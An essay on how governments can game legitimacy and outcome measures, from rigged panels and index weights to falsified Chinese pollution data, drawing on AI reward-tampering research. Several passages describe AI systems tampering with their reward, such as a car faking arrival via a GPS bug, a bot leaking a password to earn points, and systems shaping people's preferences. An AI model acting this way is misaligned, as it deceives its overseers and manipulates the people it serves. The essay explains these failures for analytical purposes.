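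When both systems could predict that the north panel would answer "easy" and the south panel "hard", the ordinary system still went to the north panel for its answer. It scored 9.5, while the other system started work immediately and scored 9.9. When the panels answered independently, the ordinary system asked the south panel because it was closer. It averaged 5.2 by its own measure but only 2.45 by the correct standard, while the other system averaged 5.0.

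The result most relevant to politics came when both panels would have said "hard". Under the simulation's rules, the two standards counted equally until the system asked a panel, so the ordinary system never asked. It pursued the easy standard and scored 4.9 points by its own measure, but −0.1 by the hard standard. The other system did what the panels would have wanted and earned 0.9. A government that expects a damaging survey has the same reason not to hold one, provided an easier standard applies in the meantime. A grid with twelve squares is no evidence of how often real governments behave like this, but it does show that they could do so without anyone falsifying an answer.

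### Tracing the loop with arrows

A causal influence diagram makes it easier to find the places where a system can get at its own measure. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams for AI systems that people train by reward. A square marks a decision, a diamond marks the score, circles mark everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram of the waterworks would include these two paths:

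$$\text{action} \to \text{water supply} \to \text{score}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{residents' standard} \to \text{score}$$

Residents want the government to raise its score by the upper path. The lower path is the part of the loop that runs through their minds. A system can have an incentive to change something to raise its score only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to the score. If no such path runs through the residents' standard, the government can't raise its score by changing that standard. Because an arrow means only that an effect is possible, a diagram can't prove that an incentive exists, although it can rule one out. Its reliability depends on the decisions about which arrows to leave out.

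*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns a point for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, and indirectly by changing the user's opinions. To separate these effects, the paper defines the clicks the user would give if she held the opinions she would have formed after seeing only apolitical posts. The equivalent for a government would be the approval its actual conduct would earn from residents whose opinions it had not shaped. Propaganda can't raise that number, but someone has to estimate it.

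An arrow is easy to overlook, as an example in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* shows. Wireheading means getting at one's own reward directly, as rats did when experimenters wired a lever to the pleasure centres of their brains. In the example, a bot earns points for admitting users to the private part of a forum if they know the password. Letting the bot send a fixed message that asks for the password does no harm, but if it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. By the same logic, a government has no influence on panel members' answer if it may only notify them of the date of their meeting, but it has a lot if it may write the covering letter.

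A system can also bypass the standard by tampering with the instruments used to measure it. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived and stops driving. An uninfluenceable standard does nothing to prevent this. One remedy they discuss is to score an AI system on its own best estimate of the facts, which it needs to keep accurate for planning. Evaluators could similarly judge a government on the figures it uses internally. That would work only as long as outsiders could read those figures and the government didn't start keeping a separate, false set to show them.

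### The standard that would have applied

Armstrong and colleagues have a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with the example of an envelope. If we tell an AI system to pursue whatever goal somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, the standard is uninfluenceable because the system can't change the note. If we tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. The third option is to tell it to pursue the goal the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if we had never switched the system on. It can still write its own note, but it gains nothing by doing so, because that note isn't evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

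The general version uses a default policy $\pi_0$, which somebody sets in advance:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

For each possible environment, the formula uses the standard the system would have learned under the default policy. The system's actual policy is not part of the formula. If the default is to ask the north panel, the standard is whatever the north panel would have said under that default, even if the government instead consults the south panel or tries to win the north panel's favor.

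But the power to pick the standard has now passed from the government to whoever wrote the default. If the north panel would have said "easy" and the south panel "hard", a default that names the north panel gives the government the easy standard, just as rigging would have. No default is obviously neutral, because people change their minds even when nobody manipulates them, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

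The method also requires precise definitions in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that if the rule is "ask a parent", somebody has to define "ask" and "parent". For the city, somebody would have to decide whether a leading question counts as asking, and whether the north panel is still the north panel after the government has filled half its seats with municipal employees. A government that can settle these points later can steer the standard by choosing the definitions.

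The most serious drawback is that people lose much of their power to change the standard. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because anyone who can influence the people revising the standard can influence the revision. Everitt and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that a system which follows the counterfactual standard may ignore a genuine revision because people would not have made it under the default. If the city plans a reservoir that would flood a valley, for example, residents who had never thought about the valley may discover that they care about it. They would never have said so under a default with no reservoir, so their discovery would not affect the standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call a related danger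 "reward lock-in". A democracy is riggable by design under this test, because elections exist so that people can revise their instructions to a government while it is governing.

Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise for AI, in which designers would build the system to plan as if the current method of learning the standard will stay in place. The system would then have no reason to resist or encourage changes to the method, and people could replace the method if it started to go wrong. This seems to me the more attractive design for an AI system with public duties, but it depends on making the system indifferent to changes in how the standard is learned, and no cabinet facing an election has ever had that indifference.

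They also consider treating what people really want as a hidden fact, and everything people say as evidence of it. The system then has no reason to corrupt the evidence, since bad evidence would only mislead it. However, the designer has to specify beforehand how much weight to give each kind of evidence, including answers the system has distorted, and cannot learn this from the data. Rossi's filter similarly leaves its threshold unspecified. A system seeking better evidence might also use unpleasant methods, such as interrogating people by force.

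### Raw approval passes the test

Suppose the standard is "get as many residents as possible to say they are satisfied". This standard is formally uninfluenceable because no action can change it, but a government can still meet it with propaganda. Uninfluenceability only requires that the government be unable to change the rule that turns events into a score. The government can still change the events, which here include residents' opinions.

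*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* shows how general this problem is. If a system pressures people into choosing the easier of two goals, we can describe its behaviour as rigging its standard, or as honestly pursuing a single fixed standard that rewards whichever goal people ask for. We can't determine mathematically which description is right.

Sometimes we want the fixed standard. A surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent, but nobody minds if she explains why the operation would help, even though she is trying to change the answer that will bind her. The same discussion compares an AI system that talks someone into trying strawberries, which they expect to hate and will come to love, with one that forces heroin on someone who will afterwards ask for more. We would allow the first but not the second, though both systems change what a person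 wants and then satisfy the new want. If a system is extremely persuasive, arguing might be almost the same as forcing. Somebody therefore has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable before the test can be applied, and Williams and his critics had got stuck on that question.

### Questions to put to a legitimacy measure

Much of the theory translates into questions that one can ask about a measure without any mathematics.

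1. What is the number supposed to be evidence of? If the answer is "good government" or "what residents want when left alone", one can ask whether the government is able to corrupt the evidence. If approval is itself the goal, propaganda is a legitimate way of reaching it.
2. Can the government's actions affect the standard, the instrument that takes the reading, or both? An honest meter doesn't help if the ministry has taught residents not to want water, and a standard beyond the ministry's reach doesn't help if the ministry owns the meter.
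3. Who decides whom to ask, when and in what words, and what do they know when they decide? A government can't exploit a choice of panel that a random draw makes for it, unless it can rerun the draw.
4. What score does the government get if nobody takes the measurement? Unless a missing survey costs at least as much as a bad one, a government that expects bad results should be expected to cancel it.
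5. If the measure compares actual opinion with opinion under some default, who chose the default, and did they know which answer it would give?
6. Who can revise the standard, and how easily can the government influence them? If the answer is "nobody", residents are stuck with whatever they wanted on the day somebody wrote the standard down. If the answer is "the residents, whenever they like", a persuasive government can get them to ask for something easier.

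## Judging by outcomes instead of opinions

One way to keep a government from raising its score by persuading residents to ask for less is to score it on outcomes, such as deaths, incomes, murders and departures, which statisticians can measure without asking for opinions. Persuasion then adds nothing to the score, so a government that divides its effort between services and persuasion does best by putting all of it into services. But somebody has to decide which outcomes count and how much weight each gets, and a persuasive government can try to influence that decision.

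### How an index turns years and dollars into one number

The best-known outcome index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for 193 countries. It combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how it is calculated.

Years and dollars need a common scale before anyone can combine them. UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum for each indicator, and scores a country by how far it has got from one to the other:

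$$I = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

For life expectancy, the minimum is 20 years and the maximum is 85, so Costa Rica, at 80.8 years, scores (80.8 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.935. The education score averages two scores calculated the same way, one for the schooling children can expect and one for the schooling adults have had. UNDP takes the logarithm of income first, reasoning that an extra dollar does less for richer people. Each doubling of income therefore adds 0.105 to the income score, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000, and income above $75,000 per person adds nothing.

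UNDP then multiplies the three scores together, each raised to the power of its weight:

$$\text{HDI} = I_{\text{health}}^{1/3} \cdot I_{\text{education}}^{1/3} \cdot I_{\text{income}}^{1/3}$$

Equal weighting is a choice, and different weights can reverse a ranking. The 2023 figures below come from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), except those in the last row, which weight health at one half and education and income at a quarter each.

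| | Brunei | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Health score | 0.851 | 0.935 |
| Education score | 0.691 | 0.746 |
| Income score | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Index with health at one half | 0.841 | 0.856 |

Under the official weights, Brunei, an oil-rich sultanate, ranks above Costa Rica, a democracy with less than a third of Brunei's income per head. Costa Rica overtakes Brunei if the weight on health rises from 33 to about 38 per cent and education and income share the remainder equally. Neither ranking contains an error, because the weights express how much a longer life is worth in schooling and money, and people who read the data correctly can disagree about that.

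A country that beats another on all three scores, however, will rank above it under any weights. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* shows that some but not all HDI comparisons hold under every set of weights. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* applies a similar test to countries' progress over time. For more than two-thirds of the improvements between 1980 and 2013, some reasonable-looking set of weights would have made the improvement disappear.

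The index also gives governments credit for luck, such as Brunei's oil. UNDP publishes each country's income rank minus its HDI rank, which is −51 for Brunei and +6 for Costa Rica. If the aim is to judge governments, this kind of gap is arguably a better guide than the HDI level, because it reflects what a government did with what it had. But whoever chooses between the gap and the level again decides which government ranks higher.

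### Who chooses what counts

*Weights, Robustness & Composite Indicators* (Seth, 2021) describes composite indices as involving many choices that their producer is free to make. A government that produces an index of its own legitimacy will probably make those choices in its own favor.

Tofallis avoids this problem by first finding the weights that give each country its highest score, then using a regression on those scores to derive a single set of weights for all countries. Life expectancy receives the highest weight. But these weights come entirely from the countries' statistics, so they contain no information about whether Costa Ricans would rather have longer lives or more money.

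In practice, governments have considerable say in which outcomes they are judged by. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators to supplement GDP, covering income, health, social cohesion, the quality of institutions and how satisfied people say they are with their lives. UN member states requested the proposal and asked for "country-owned" indicators, so the group wants each government to publish its own dashboard, adapted to national priorities. This is reasonable because countries differ and a ministry will ignore a foreign scorecard it had no part in, but a government with bad air and good schools could then emphasize education over air quality. The group also recommends an annual report that applies one framework to all countries, which would make such choices easier to spot.

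The democratic alternative is to let citizens set the weights. A survey could ask people how much they care about outcomes such as prices, safety and health, and the index could weight each one accordingly. This is appealing, but it lets the government influence the index through persuasion again. A government with a failing economy could improve its score by convincing people that other things matter more, even if they know the economy is doing badly.

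### Tomatoes and bullets

Turkey's economy was failing in 2019. The lira had lost about a third of its value against the dollar the year before, annual inflation had peaked at 25 per cent, and unemployment had passed 14 per cent. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told a rally that the opposition kept talking about tomatoes and eggplants when people should think about the price of a bullet.

A survey experiment that summer, detailed in the *Appendix for Effectiveness of Incumbent's Strategic Communication during Economic Crisis*, tested whether this sort of talk works. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of 2,027 adults at home and reminded all of them that the cost of living had risen a lot. A control group heard nothing more. Seven other groups of about 250 people each heard one additional message modelled on real statements by politicians and pundits.

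In two of these messages, Erdoğan said that Turkey's struggle for survival was more important than the cost of living, and in one of the two he added that foreign powers were attacking the country. In a third, experts with no party ties said that the struggle for survival was more important. The other four shifted the blame for rising prices to foreign powers, the world economy or institutions such as the central bank. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how responsible the government was for the rise in prices, how important the rise was to their political preferences, and how much they approved of the government's policies for dealing with it.

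| Message | Government's responsibility | Importance of prices | Approval of economic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group's average) | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Erdoğan: security matters more | −0.03 | −0.68 | +0.70 |
| Experts: security matters more | −0.29 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Erdoğan: foreign powers are to blame | −0.54 | −0.01 | +0.35 |

The last three rows show changes relative to the control group. Blaming foreigners persuaded people that the government was somewhat less responsible, but the rise in approval was too small to distinguish from chance. Changing the subject to security worked better. People who heard that security mattered more still held the government responsible for prices, but they cared less about prices and rated its handling of them more highly. A statistical breakdown attributes about 60 per cent of the gain in approval from Erdoğan's plain security message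 to the drop in how important people considered prices. That figure assumes that nothing else affected both answers, which a survey can't guarantee. Government supporters and independents changed their views, but opposition supporters did not.

These results can be used to estimate roughly how the same message would affect an outcome index with citizens' own weights. Suppose the index covers only the economy and security, people rate the importance of each at 8.0, and the government scores 30 out of 100 on the economy and 70 on security. The index is then 50. If Erdoğan's message lowers the importance of the economy to 7.32, its share of the weight falls from 50 to 47.8 per cent and the index rises to 50.9. In the experiment, approval of economic policy rose by the equivalent of 7 points out of 100. So the index would greatly reduce, but not remove, the reward for changing the subject. The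 experiment used one short message that an interviewer read out once, whereas groups close to the ruling party owned nine of Turkey's ten most-watched television channels at the time.

Governments can't always distract people from economic problems. *How Incumbents Survive Economic Crises* reports an experiment with 2,400 people before Turkey's 2023 election, when inflation was again severe. Government rhetoric about social and cultural issues had no effect on attitudes. Rhetoric about the economy, which praised the government's record and called the opposition incompetent, did have an effect, especially on people outside the government's base. Such rhetoric would not affect an outcome index, because inflation is the same whoever people think would handle it better. Prices also matter outside semi-authoritarian countries. *Inflation and incumbent support* found, days before the 2024 American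 presidential election, that getting people to think about inflation reduced their support for the incumbent.

The obvious defence is to fix the index's weights in advance for, say, ten years. During that time, a government can't raise its score by changing what people care about. But if people come to care more about clean air for good reasons, the index won't reflect that until the ten years are up.

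### What nobody counts

Even if the weights are fixed and the statistics are honest, a government can shift effort from what the index leaves out to what it measures, which raises its score without improving how it governs overall.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied English hospitals in the early 2000s, when the government gave each one a public star rating that depended heavily on waiting times. A bad rating could cost a chief executive their job. The targets helped cut the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by the spring of 2004. But the Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident records showed that 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two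 years, which was probably an underestimate.

Bevan and Hood point out that a system of targets treats a part as if it stood for the whole. It assumes that the unmeasured part either doesn't matter or will change along with the measured part. The second assumption may well be true before there are targets, since a well-run hospital tends to handle both new and follow-up appointments properly. But the target itself breaks the connection, as Goodhart's law describes and as happened in an eye clinic.

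The political scientist Jeremy Wallace describes a similar problem on a much larger scale in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022). After Mao's death, Wallace argues, China's leaders stopped judging local officials mainly by ideology and began to judge them by a few numbers, above all economic growth, without looking closely at how they achieved it. The economy grew spectacularly, but corruption, pollution and debt, which those numbers didn't measure, built up. He sees Xi Jinping's campaigns against corruption and for tighter party control as partly a response to these problems. Much of the growth was real, which suggests that judging officials by outcomes can cause harm even when they don't falsify the numbers.

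Adding more indicators helps up to a point, which is one reason to prefer the UN group's 31 to UNDP's handful. But the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an important task can't be measured at all, strong rewards for the measurable tasks can do more harm than weak rewards. An AI system that ran a city on an outcome index would face the same incentive as the managers in Bristol, and it might be considerably better at finding what the index leaves out.

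### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes futarchy, the most thorough scheme for government by outcomes. Elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare, and betting markets choose policies by forecasting which ones would raise it.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a reservoir, and that its welfare measure runs from 0 to 100.

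1. Traders buy and sell an asset that will pay one dollar per point of welfare, measured in ten years' time, on condition that the city builds the reservoir. If it doesn't, the exchange cancels these trades and everyone gets their money back.
2. They also trade a second asset that pays in the same way, on condition that the city does not build it.
3. The first asset settles at $62 and the second at $58 (ignoring interest). The market therefore expects welfare of 62 with the reservoir and 58 without.
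4. Since the forecast clearly favours the reservoir, the city builds it.
5. Ten years later officials measure welfare and pay the holders of the first asset.

This removes one way for a government to benefit from shaping beliefs. In an ordinary democracy, a government can win support for a useless reservoir by convincing voters that it will end the water shortage. In a futarchy, voters' opinion of the reservoir has no effect, and traders who believe the propaganda will lose money to those who don't. A government could try to push the price up by buying the first asset itself, but other traders could then profit by pushing it back down. In a laboratory market that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran in 2006, participants with a reason to distort the price failed to make it less accurate, but none of them had a government's money to spend.

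Another problem is that the prices show how welfare correlates with the decision, not what the decision causes. If the mayor vetoes the reservoir whenever she privately learns that the city is heading for bankruptcy, welfare will be higher when the city builds the reservoir, even if it is useless.

Hanson's scheme leaves the choice of values to politics, so that choice is open to everything seen in the Turkish experiment. A government that would do badly on prices can still campaign for a welfare measure based mostly on security. If bets pay out on the definition of welfare in force ten years later, bettors will favor a policy of talking voters into an easier definition. Using the definition in force on the day of the bet prevents this, but policies then go on serving values that voters may have abandoned.

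The problem is more alarming if the welfare measure includes how satisfied people say they are. Suppose somebody proposes a television series that portrays the water ministry as heroic, and the series would raise the measure by three points through its effect on satisfaction. Honest, well-informed traders will forecast that increase, and the series will become policy even if no official is cynical. The better the market forecasts, the more reliably it will select propaganda that works. I think this is a decisive reason to keep opinions out of the welfare measure in a futarchy, and it applies equally to an AI system that plans by forecasting its own score.

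Governing by conditional markets has had little practical use. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, has used them to accept or reject proposals since 2023. Its measure of welfare is the price of its own token, so it tests betting on which proposals would increase welfare, but not voting on how to define welfare.

### Leaving, and being happy

Emigration looks like an attractive indicator because moving abroad takes money and effort. To avoid trouble, a resident may tell a pollster she's satisfied, but she is unlikely to sell her home and learn a new language just to express an opinion. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, which was stronger evidence of discontent than an official survey could have provided.

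Emigration from East Germany fell to almost nothing after the government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, although life there had not improved. Emigration also depends on whether other countries issue visas and whether people can afford the journey, so the very poorest may stay however badly their government treats them. A measure based on emigration would have to include only countries whose citizens are free to leave, or give countries with closed borders the worst possible score.

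Beliefs affect departures too, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those in areas the signal didn't reach. Viewers were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime, despite seeing pictures of Western shops, apparently because they watched mainly for entertainment. The regional pattern of applications for exit visas fitted this finding. A government that wants to reduce emigration may therefore do better by broadcasting entertainment than by promoting its ideology.

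The usual question about happiness asks people to rate their lives and doesn't mention the government, so praise for the water ministry has no obvious way to affect the answers. But the answers are surprisingly easy to shift. The economist Angus Deaton found in 2012 that when Gallup's interviewers asked Americans about politics first, ratings of their own lives dropped sharply. The average fell about as far as it would have if three-quarters of the population had lost their jobs, so whoever controls the order of the questions can change the results substantially.

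People also adjust to what they have. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that very deprived people may learn to take pleasure in small comforts because wanting more would be unbearable, and that a measure of satisfaction will then understate how badly off they are. A government can encourage this by teaching that hardship is normal or that other countries have it worse. The happiness researchers Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have warned against making happiness an official target, because governments would then start to manipulate the indicator.

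Emigration seems to me harder than happiness to influence by persuasion, but easier to influence by force. Outsiders can at least see force, such as a border wall, but they can't tell lowered expectations from contentment. Happiness is therefore the weaker safeguard against belief-shaping, whatever its merits as a guide for a government that isn't trying to cheat.

### Good results without permission

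A foreign army could occupy a country, run it honestly and raise life expectancy by five years. The country's scores on outcome indexes would improve, but most of us would still deny that the army had a right to be there.

A. John Simmons gives the classic version of this objection in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). The benefits a state provides may show that it's good to have, but not that it has a right to command any particular person. Simmons thinks it has that right only if the person has consented. If a stranger tends your garden well while you're on holiday, you may be pleased, but you don't owe him a fee and he can't make you keep him on.

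von Haldenwang (2016), in *Measuring Legitimacy*, makes a related point about measurement. He describes legitimation as two exchanges between rulers and ruled. In one, citizens make demands and the government meets them, buys people off or represses them. In the other, the government claims a right to rule and citizens endorse or reject the claim. Performance belongs to the first exchange. An outcome index has nothing to say about the second, so it can't replace a measure of descriptive legitimacy, however accurate it is.

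Those who ground legitimacy in performance can reply that consent is a weaker basis than results. Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to be ruled by their government, and where people do seem to agree, we still have to ask, as Williams does, whether power produced the agreement. Joseph Raz gives the most careful account of the alternative in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an authority is normally legitimate over someone if she acts better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a mother already has reason not to give her children spoiled milk. If she avoids this more reliably by following food-safety rules than by sniffing the milk, the rules have authority over her, whether or not she consented to them.

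This theory resists belief-shaping. On Raz's view, the dairy inspectors' authority depends on whether the milk is actually safe, so propaganda that merely convinces the mother it is safe gives them none. That is a considerable advantage over theories that base legitimacy on what people accept.

The occupying army is a harder case for the theory, but Raz has an answer. On some matters, it's more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Whom to marry is one, and who governs the country may well be another. An outcome index can't identify these matters, so it would score arranged marriages higher if they lasted longer. On Raz's account, authority also varies by person and subject, so the same government might have authority over a shopkeeper's milk but not a chemist's, and over milk but not religion. National life expectancy is some evidence that a government runs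 its hospitals and dairies well, but hardly any evidence that it may tell people how to pray.

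## Putting measurement under independent control

An outcome index keeps persuasion out of the score only if its figures are true, and governments usually collect those figures themselves. If Raz's dairy inspectors ran the only laboratory that tests milk, they could make their authority look well founded by recording better results than the tests showed. The obvious remedy is to have someone the government doesn't control do the measuring. China has been trying to do this with air pollution for more than a decade, and economists have documented how local officials responded to each attempt.

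### Where a reading can go wrong

Independence means something different at each stage of measurement. To report a city's air quality, for example, someone has to decide where the sensors go, keep them running, collect the readings, pay for the work and publish the results.

| Who... | What a city government could do in that role | What independence requires |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the sites and the method | put the sensors in parks, upwind of the factories | an outside body picks the sites, and the city can't move them |
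| installs and services the equipment | block an inlet or calibrate a sensor badly | city staff have no access to the station |
| reads the instrument | leave out the worst hours | readings reach outsiders before officials can edit them |
| pays | reward a monitor for good news | the monitor earns nothing from the city, for this or any other work |
| publishes | delay a bad figure or withhold it | results come out on a fixed date, and outsiders hold the raw data |

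A city that controls any one of these can improve its reported air quality without cleaning the air. Payment is probably the hardest to police, because a monitor can be formally independent and still want the city's business. Economists call it capture when a nominally independent monitor comes to serve the body it monitors.

### Blue-sky days

China has published a daily air pollution index for its major cities since 2000. In the first decade, cities measured their own air and the central government graded them on what they reported. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", whatever colour the sky was. Between 2006 and 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points, a fifth of a city's environmental grade. If *p* is the share of blue-sky days in the year, a city received

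$$\text{points} = 20 \times \frac{p - 0.30}{0.55},$$

with no points below 30 per cent and all 20 above 85 per cent. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. Bringing the index down from 300 to 110 earned a city nothing, and bringing it down from 101 to 100 earned the full tenth. There was a prize at stake too. As Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012) explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a city needed at least 80 per cent blue-sky days, and from 2007 at least 85 per cent, to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city".

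Officials therefore had most to gain from misreporting days that had just missed the cut-off. An analysis by the environmental consultant Steven Q. Andrews, described in Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, found that Chengdu had 52 days just below the cut-off in 2007 and none just above it.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, turned this kind of suspicion into a statistical test. They obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. Most of the days that missed the cut-off did so because of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. For each city they estimated how common PM10 readings were just below the cut-off ($f^-$) and just above it ($f^+$), and calculated

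$$\theta = \ln f^+ - \ln f^-.$$

θ is −0.69 if readings just below the cut-off are twice as common as readings just above it, and zero if they are equally common.

The test depends on nobody being able to control air pollution precisely. A city can close factories for a week and move many days from above the cut-off to below it. But wind and weather also affect the reading, so some days should still end up slightly above. A sudden drop in frequency exactly at the cut-off is hard to explain unless somebody has altered the figures. Ghanem and Zhang used the raw concentrations because the formula for the index has kinks, which can create breaks even in accurately reported data.

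Ghanem and Zhang found a significant break in 61 cities, 55 per cent of those they tested, when chance alone would have produced five or six. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. In a second test, they paired similar cities and used visibility as a rough independent check on pollution. Suspicious reports were more likely on clear days with little wind, when the view outside would have given residents no reason to doubt them.

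This is evidence that officials lowered readings that were just above the cutoff, and the test can't detect much else. A city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would pass. A break at the cutoff also doesn't show how many days officials changed. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that officials in Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

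### Taking the reading out of officials' hands

Official pollution figures came under pressure after 2008, when the American embassy in Beijing began to tweet hourly readings from its own monitor, which were typically worse than the official ones. The central government then automated the country's monitoring stations in three waves, with deadlines between January 2013 and November 2014. Cities bought new instruments for some pollutants but kept their old equipment for PM10, so the main change for PM10 was that readings went to the central government and the public in real time. Before automation, a bureau could drop the worst hours or send in a lower number.

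*Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the switch to automated reporting to estimate how much pollution the old reports had left out. It compares reported pollution at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city automated, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Actual pollution should not jump on the day an office changes how it sends in data, so any jump in reported pollution is an estimate of the earlier under-reporting.

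Reported PM10 rose immediately after automation by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. The increase was 35 per cent of the post-automation average, so the old reports had been leaving out roughly a third of the particles. The rise was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the cities that switched on their official deadline and so couldn't have picked a convenient day. Satellite measurements of haze and the monitors at American consulates showed no jump. Greenstone and colleagues cite earlier work which implies that permanently breathing air with 35 micrograms more PM10 shortens the average life in China by 2.24 years.

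They found a significant jump in 33 of the 74 cities they could test separately. Poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported more, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger evidence of manipulation in richer cities. The difference may arise because a break at the cut-off shows that officials adjusted the days that mattered for their grade, while the jump at automation captures all under-reporting, including the cruder kind. It would make sense for better-funded bureaus to cheat more selectively, though neither study tests this.

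### Cotton, water and contracts

Automation protected readings once the sensor had taken them, but officials could still alter the air that reached the sensor. In Xi'an in March 2016, local environmental staff stuffed cotton gauze into the samplers to filter out particles. According to Caixin Global's *Seven imprisoned for stuffing cotton into air pollution monitors to skew readings* (2017), the official in charge told the court that he had been under "immense pressure" because performance reviews depended so closely on the readings. He got 17 months in prison. In the metal-producing cities of Xinyu and Xinyang, officials sprayed water on the sensors, as TRT World reported in *China punishes officials for tampering with air quality readings*. The environment ministry refused to consider whether they had meant to tamper or whether the spraying had made much difference. This was sensible, since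 officials could easily claim that a truck spraying water near a sensor was only cleaning the street.

The central government responded by barring cities from running the stations. In late 2015 it invited bids to operate almost all of the nearly 1,500 national stations for three years. It divided the cities into twelve lots and gave two lots to each of six companies. The companies worked nationally, and each lot combined cities from distant provinces, so that no operator would grow too close to any local government. The ministry also paid all the operating costs. This was a careful design by the standards of the table above, but it left the companies free to sell other things to the cities they monitored.

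*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) examines 431 contracts between local environmental bureaus and the six companies from 2015 to 2018, mostly for extra monitoring in industrial zones and less urban areas. Each city had one company as its assigned monitor, and the other five could have done the same work. The paper compares how the chance of a contract changed after the reform for the assigned company and for the other five. Anything that made cities buy more monitoring in general, such as a bigger budget, would have affected all six.

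Before the reform, cities were if anything slightly less likely to buy from the company that would become their monitor. Afterwards, its chance of having a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to other companies, compared with a starting rate of 12.5 per cent. The increase occurred only in cities whose party secretary would be 57 or younger at the 2018 national congress, and therefore still eligible for promotion.

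The researchers found that reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, depending on the measure, around the date of the first such contract, while satellite estimates for the same places didn't change significantly. In a 2026 update, Fisman and colleagues put the fall in reported PM2.5, the finest particles, at about 6 per cent and the change in the satellite estimate at 0.1 per cent. Local regulators also became less strict near the stations. The chance that a factory within 15 kilometres would be penalised for air pollution fell by 44 per cent relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away, while penalties for water and noise pollution showed no such pattern.

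Nobody has caught a company accepting a contract in return for a wet sensor, so the case rests on these patterns. The satellite evidence is limited because satellite estimates follow ground readings only loosely and could miss a small real improvement. But a real improvement around the stations would be odd just when regulators were shifting penalties from the nearest factories to more distant ones. The contracts could also have more innocent explanations. A city might come to trust its monitoring company as it gets to know it, but familiarity grows gradually and the contracts increased at once. Or a city might want equipment compatible with the national stations, but Fisman and colleagues checked the list of approved equipment in one of the ministry's contracts and found nothing on it made by any of the six companies.

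The effect on the national figures was modest. About 13 per cent of cities had a side contract, and the researchers estimate that it lowered reported PM2.5 in those cities by 6.1 per cent. Reported PM2.5 fell by 4.2 per cent nationally in the year from November 2017, so side contracts account for about 0.13 × 6.1 / 4.2, or 19 per cent, of that fall. The study can't show whether the reform as a whole made the data better or worse, because every city joined at the same time. Captured companies quite possibly still reported more honestly than the cities had.

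Since January 2026, a regulation from China's State Council, the *生态环境监测条例* (2025), has barred monitoring companies from holding commissions that may conflict with each other. It doesn't spell out whether a contract with the city whose air a company measures is such a conflict. The fine is at most 200,000 yuan, plus any illegal profit. Suppose a side contract would bring in a profit of 300,000 yuan. A company that cares only about money will then take it unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 60 per cent, since

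$$p \times 200{,}000 > (1-p) \times 300{,}000 \quad \text{only if} \quad p > 0.6.$$

Falsifying the data is a more serious offence, with fines of up to 2 million yuan and a ban from the industry. With penalties that high, a 13 per cent chance of detection would be enough, but inspectors would have to prove tampering, which is much harder than finding a contract in a procurement database. The new *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which NPC Observer hosts in English, also bans anyone from interfering with samples or instructing others to do so. A month after it took effect, the environment minister said that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

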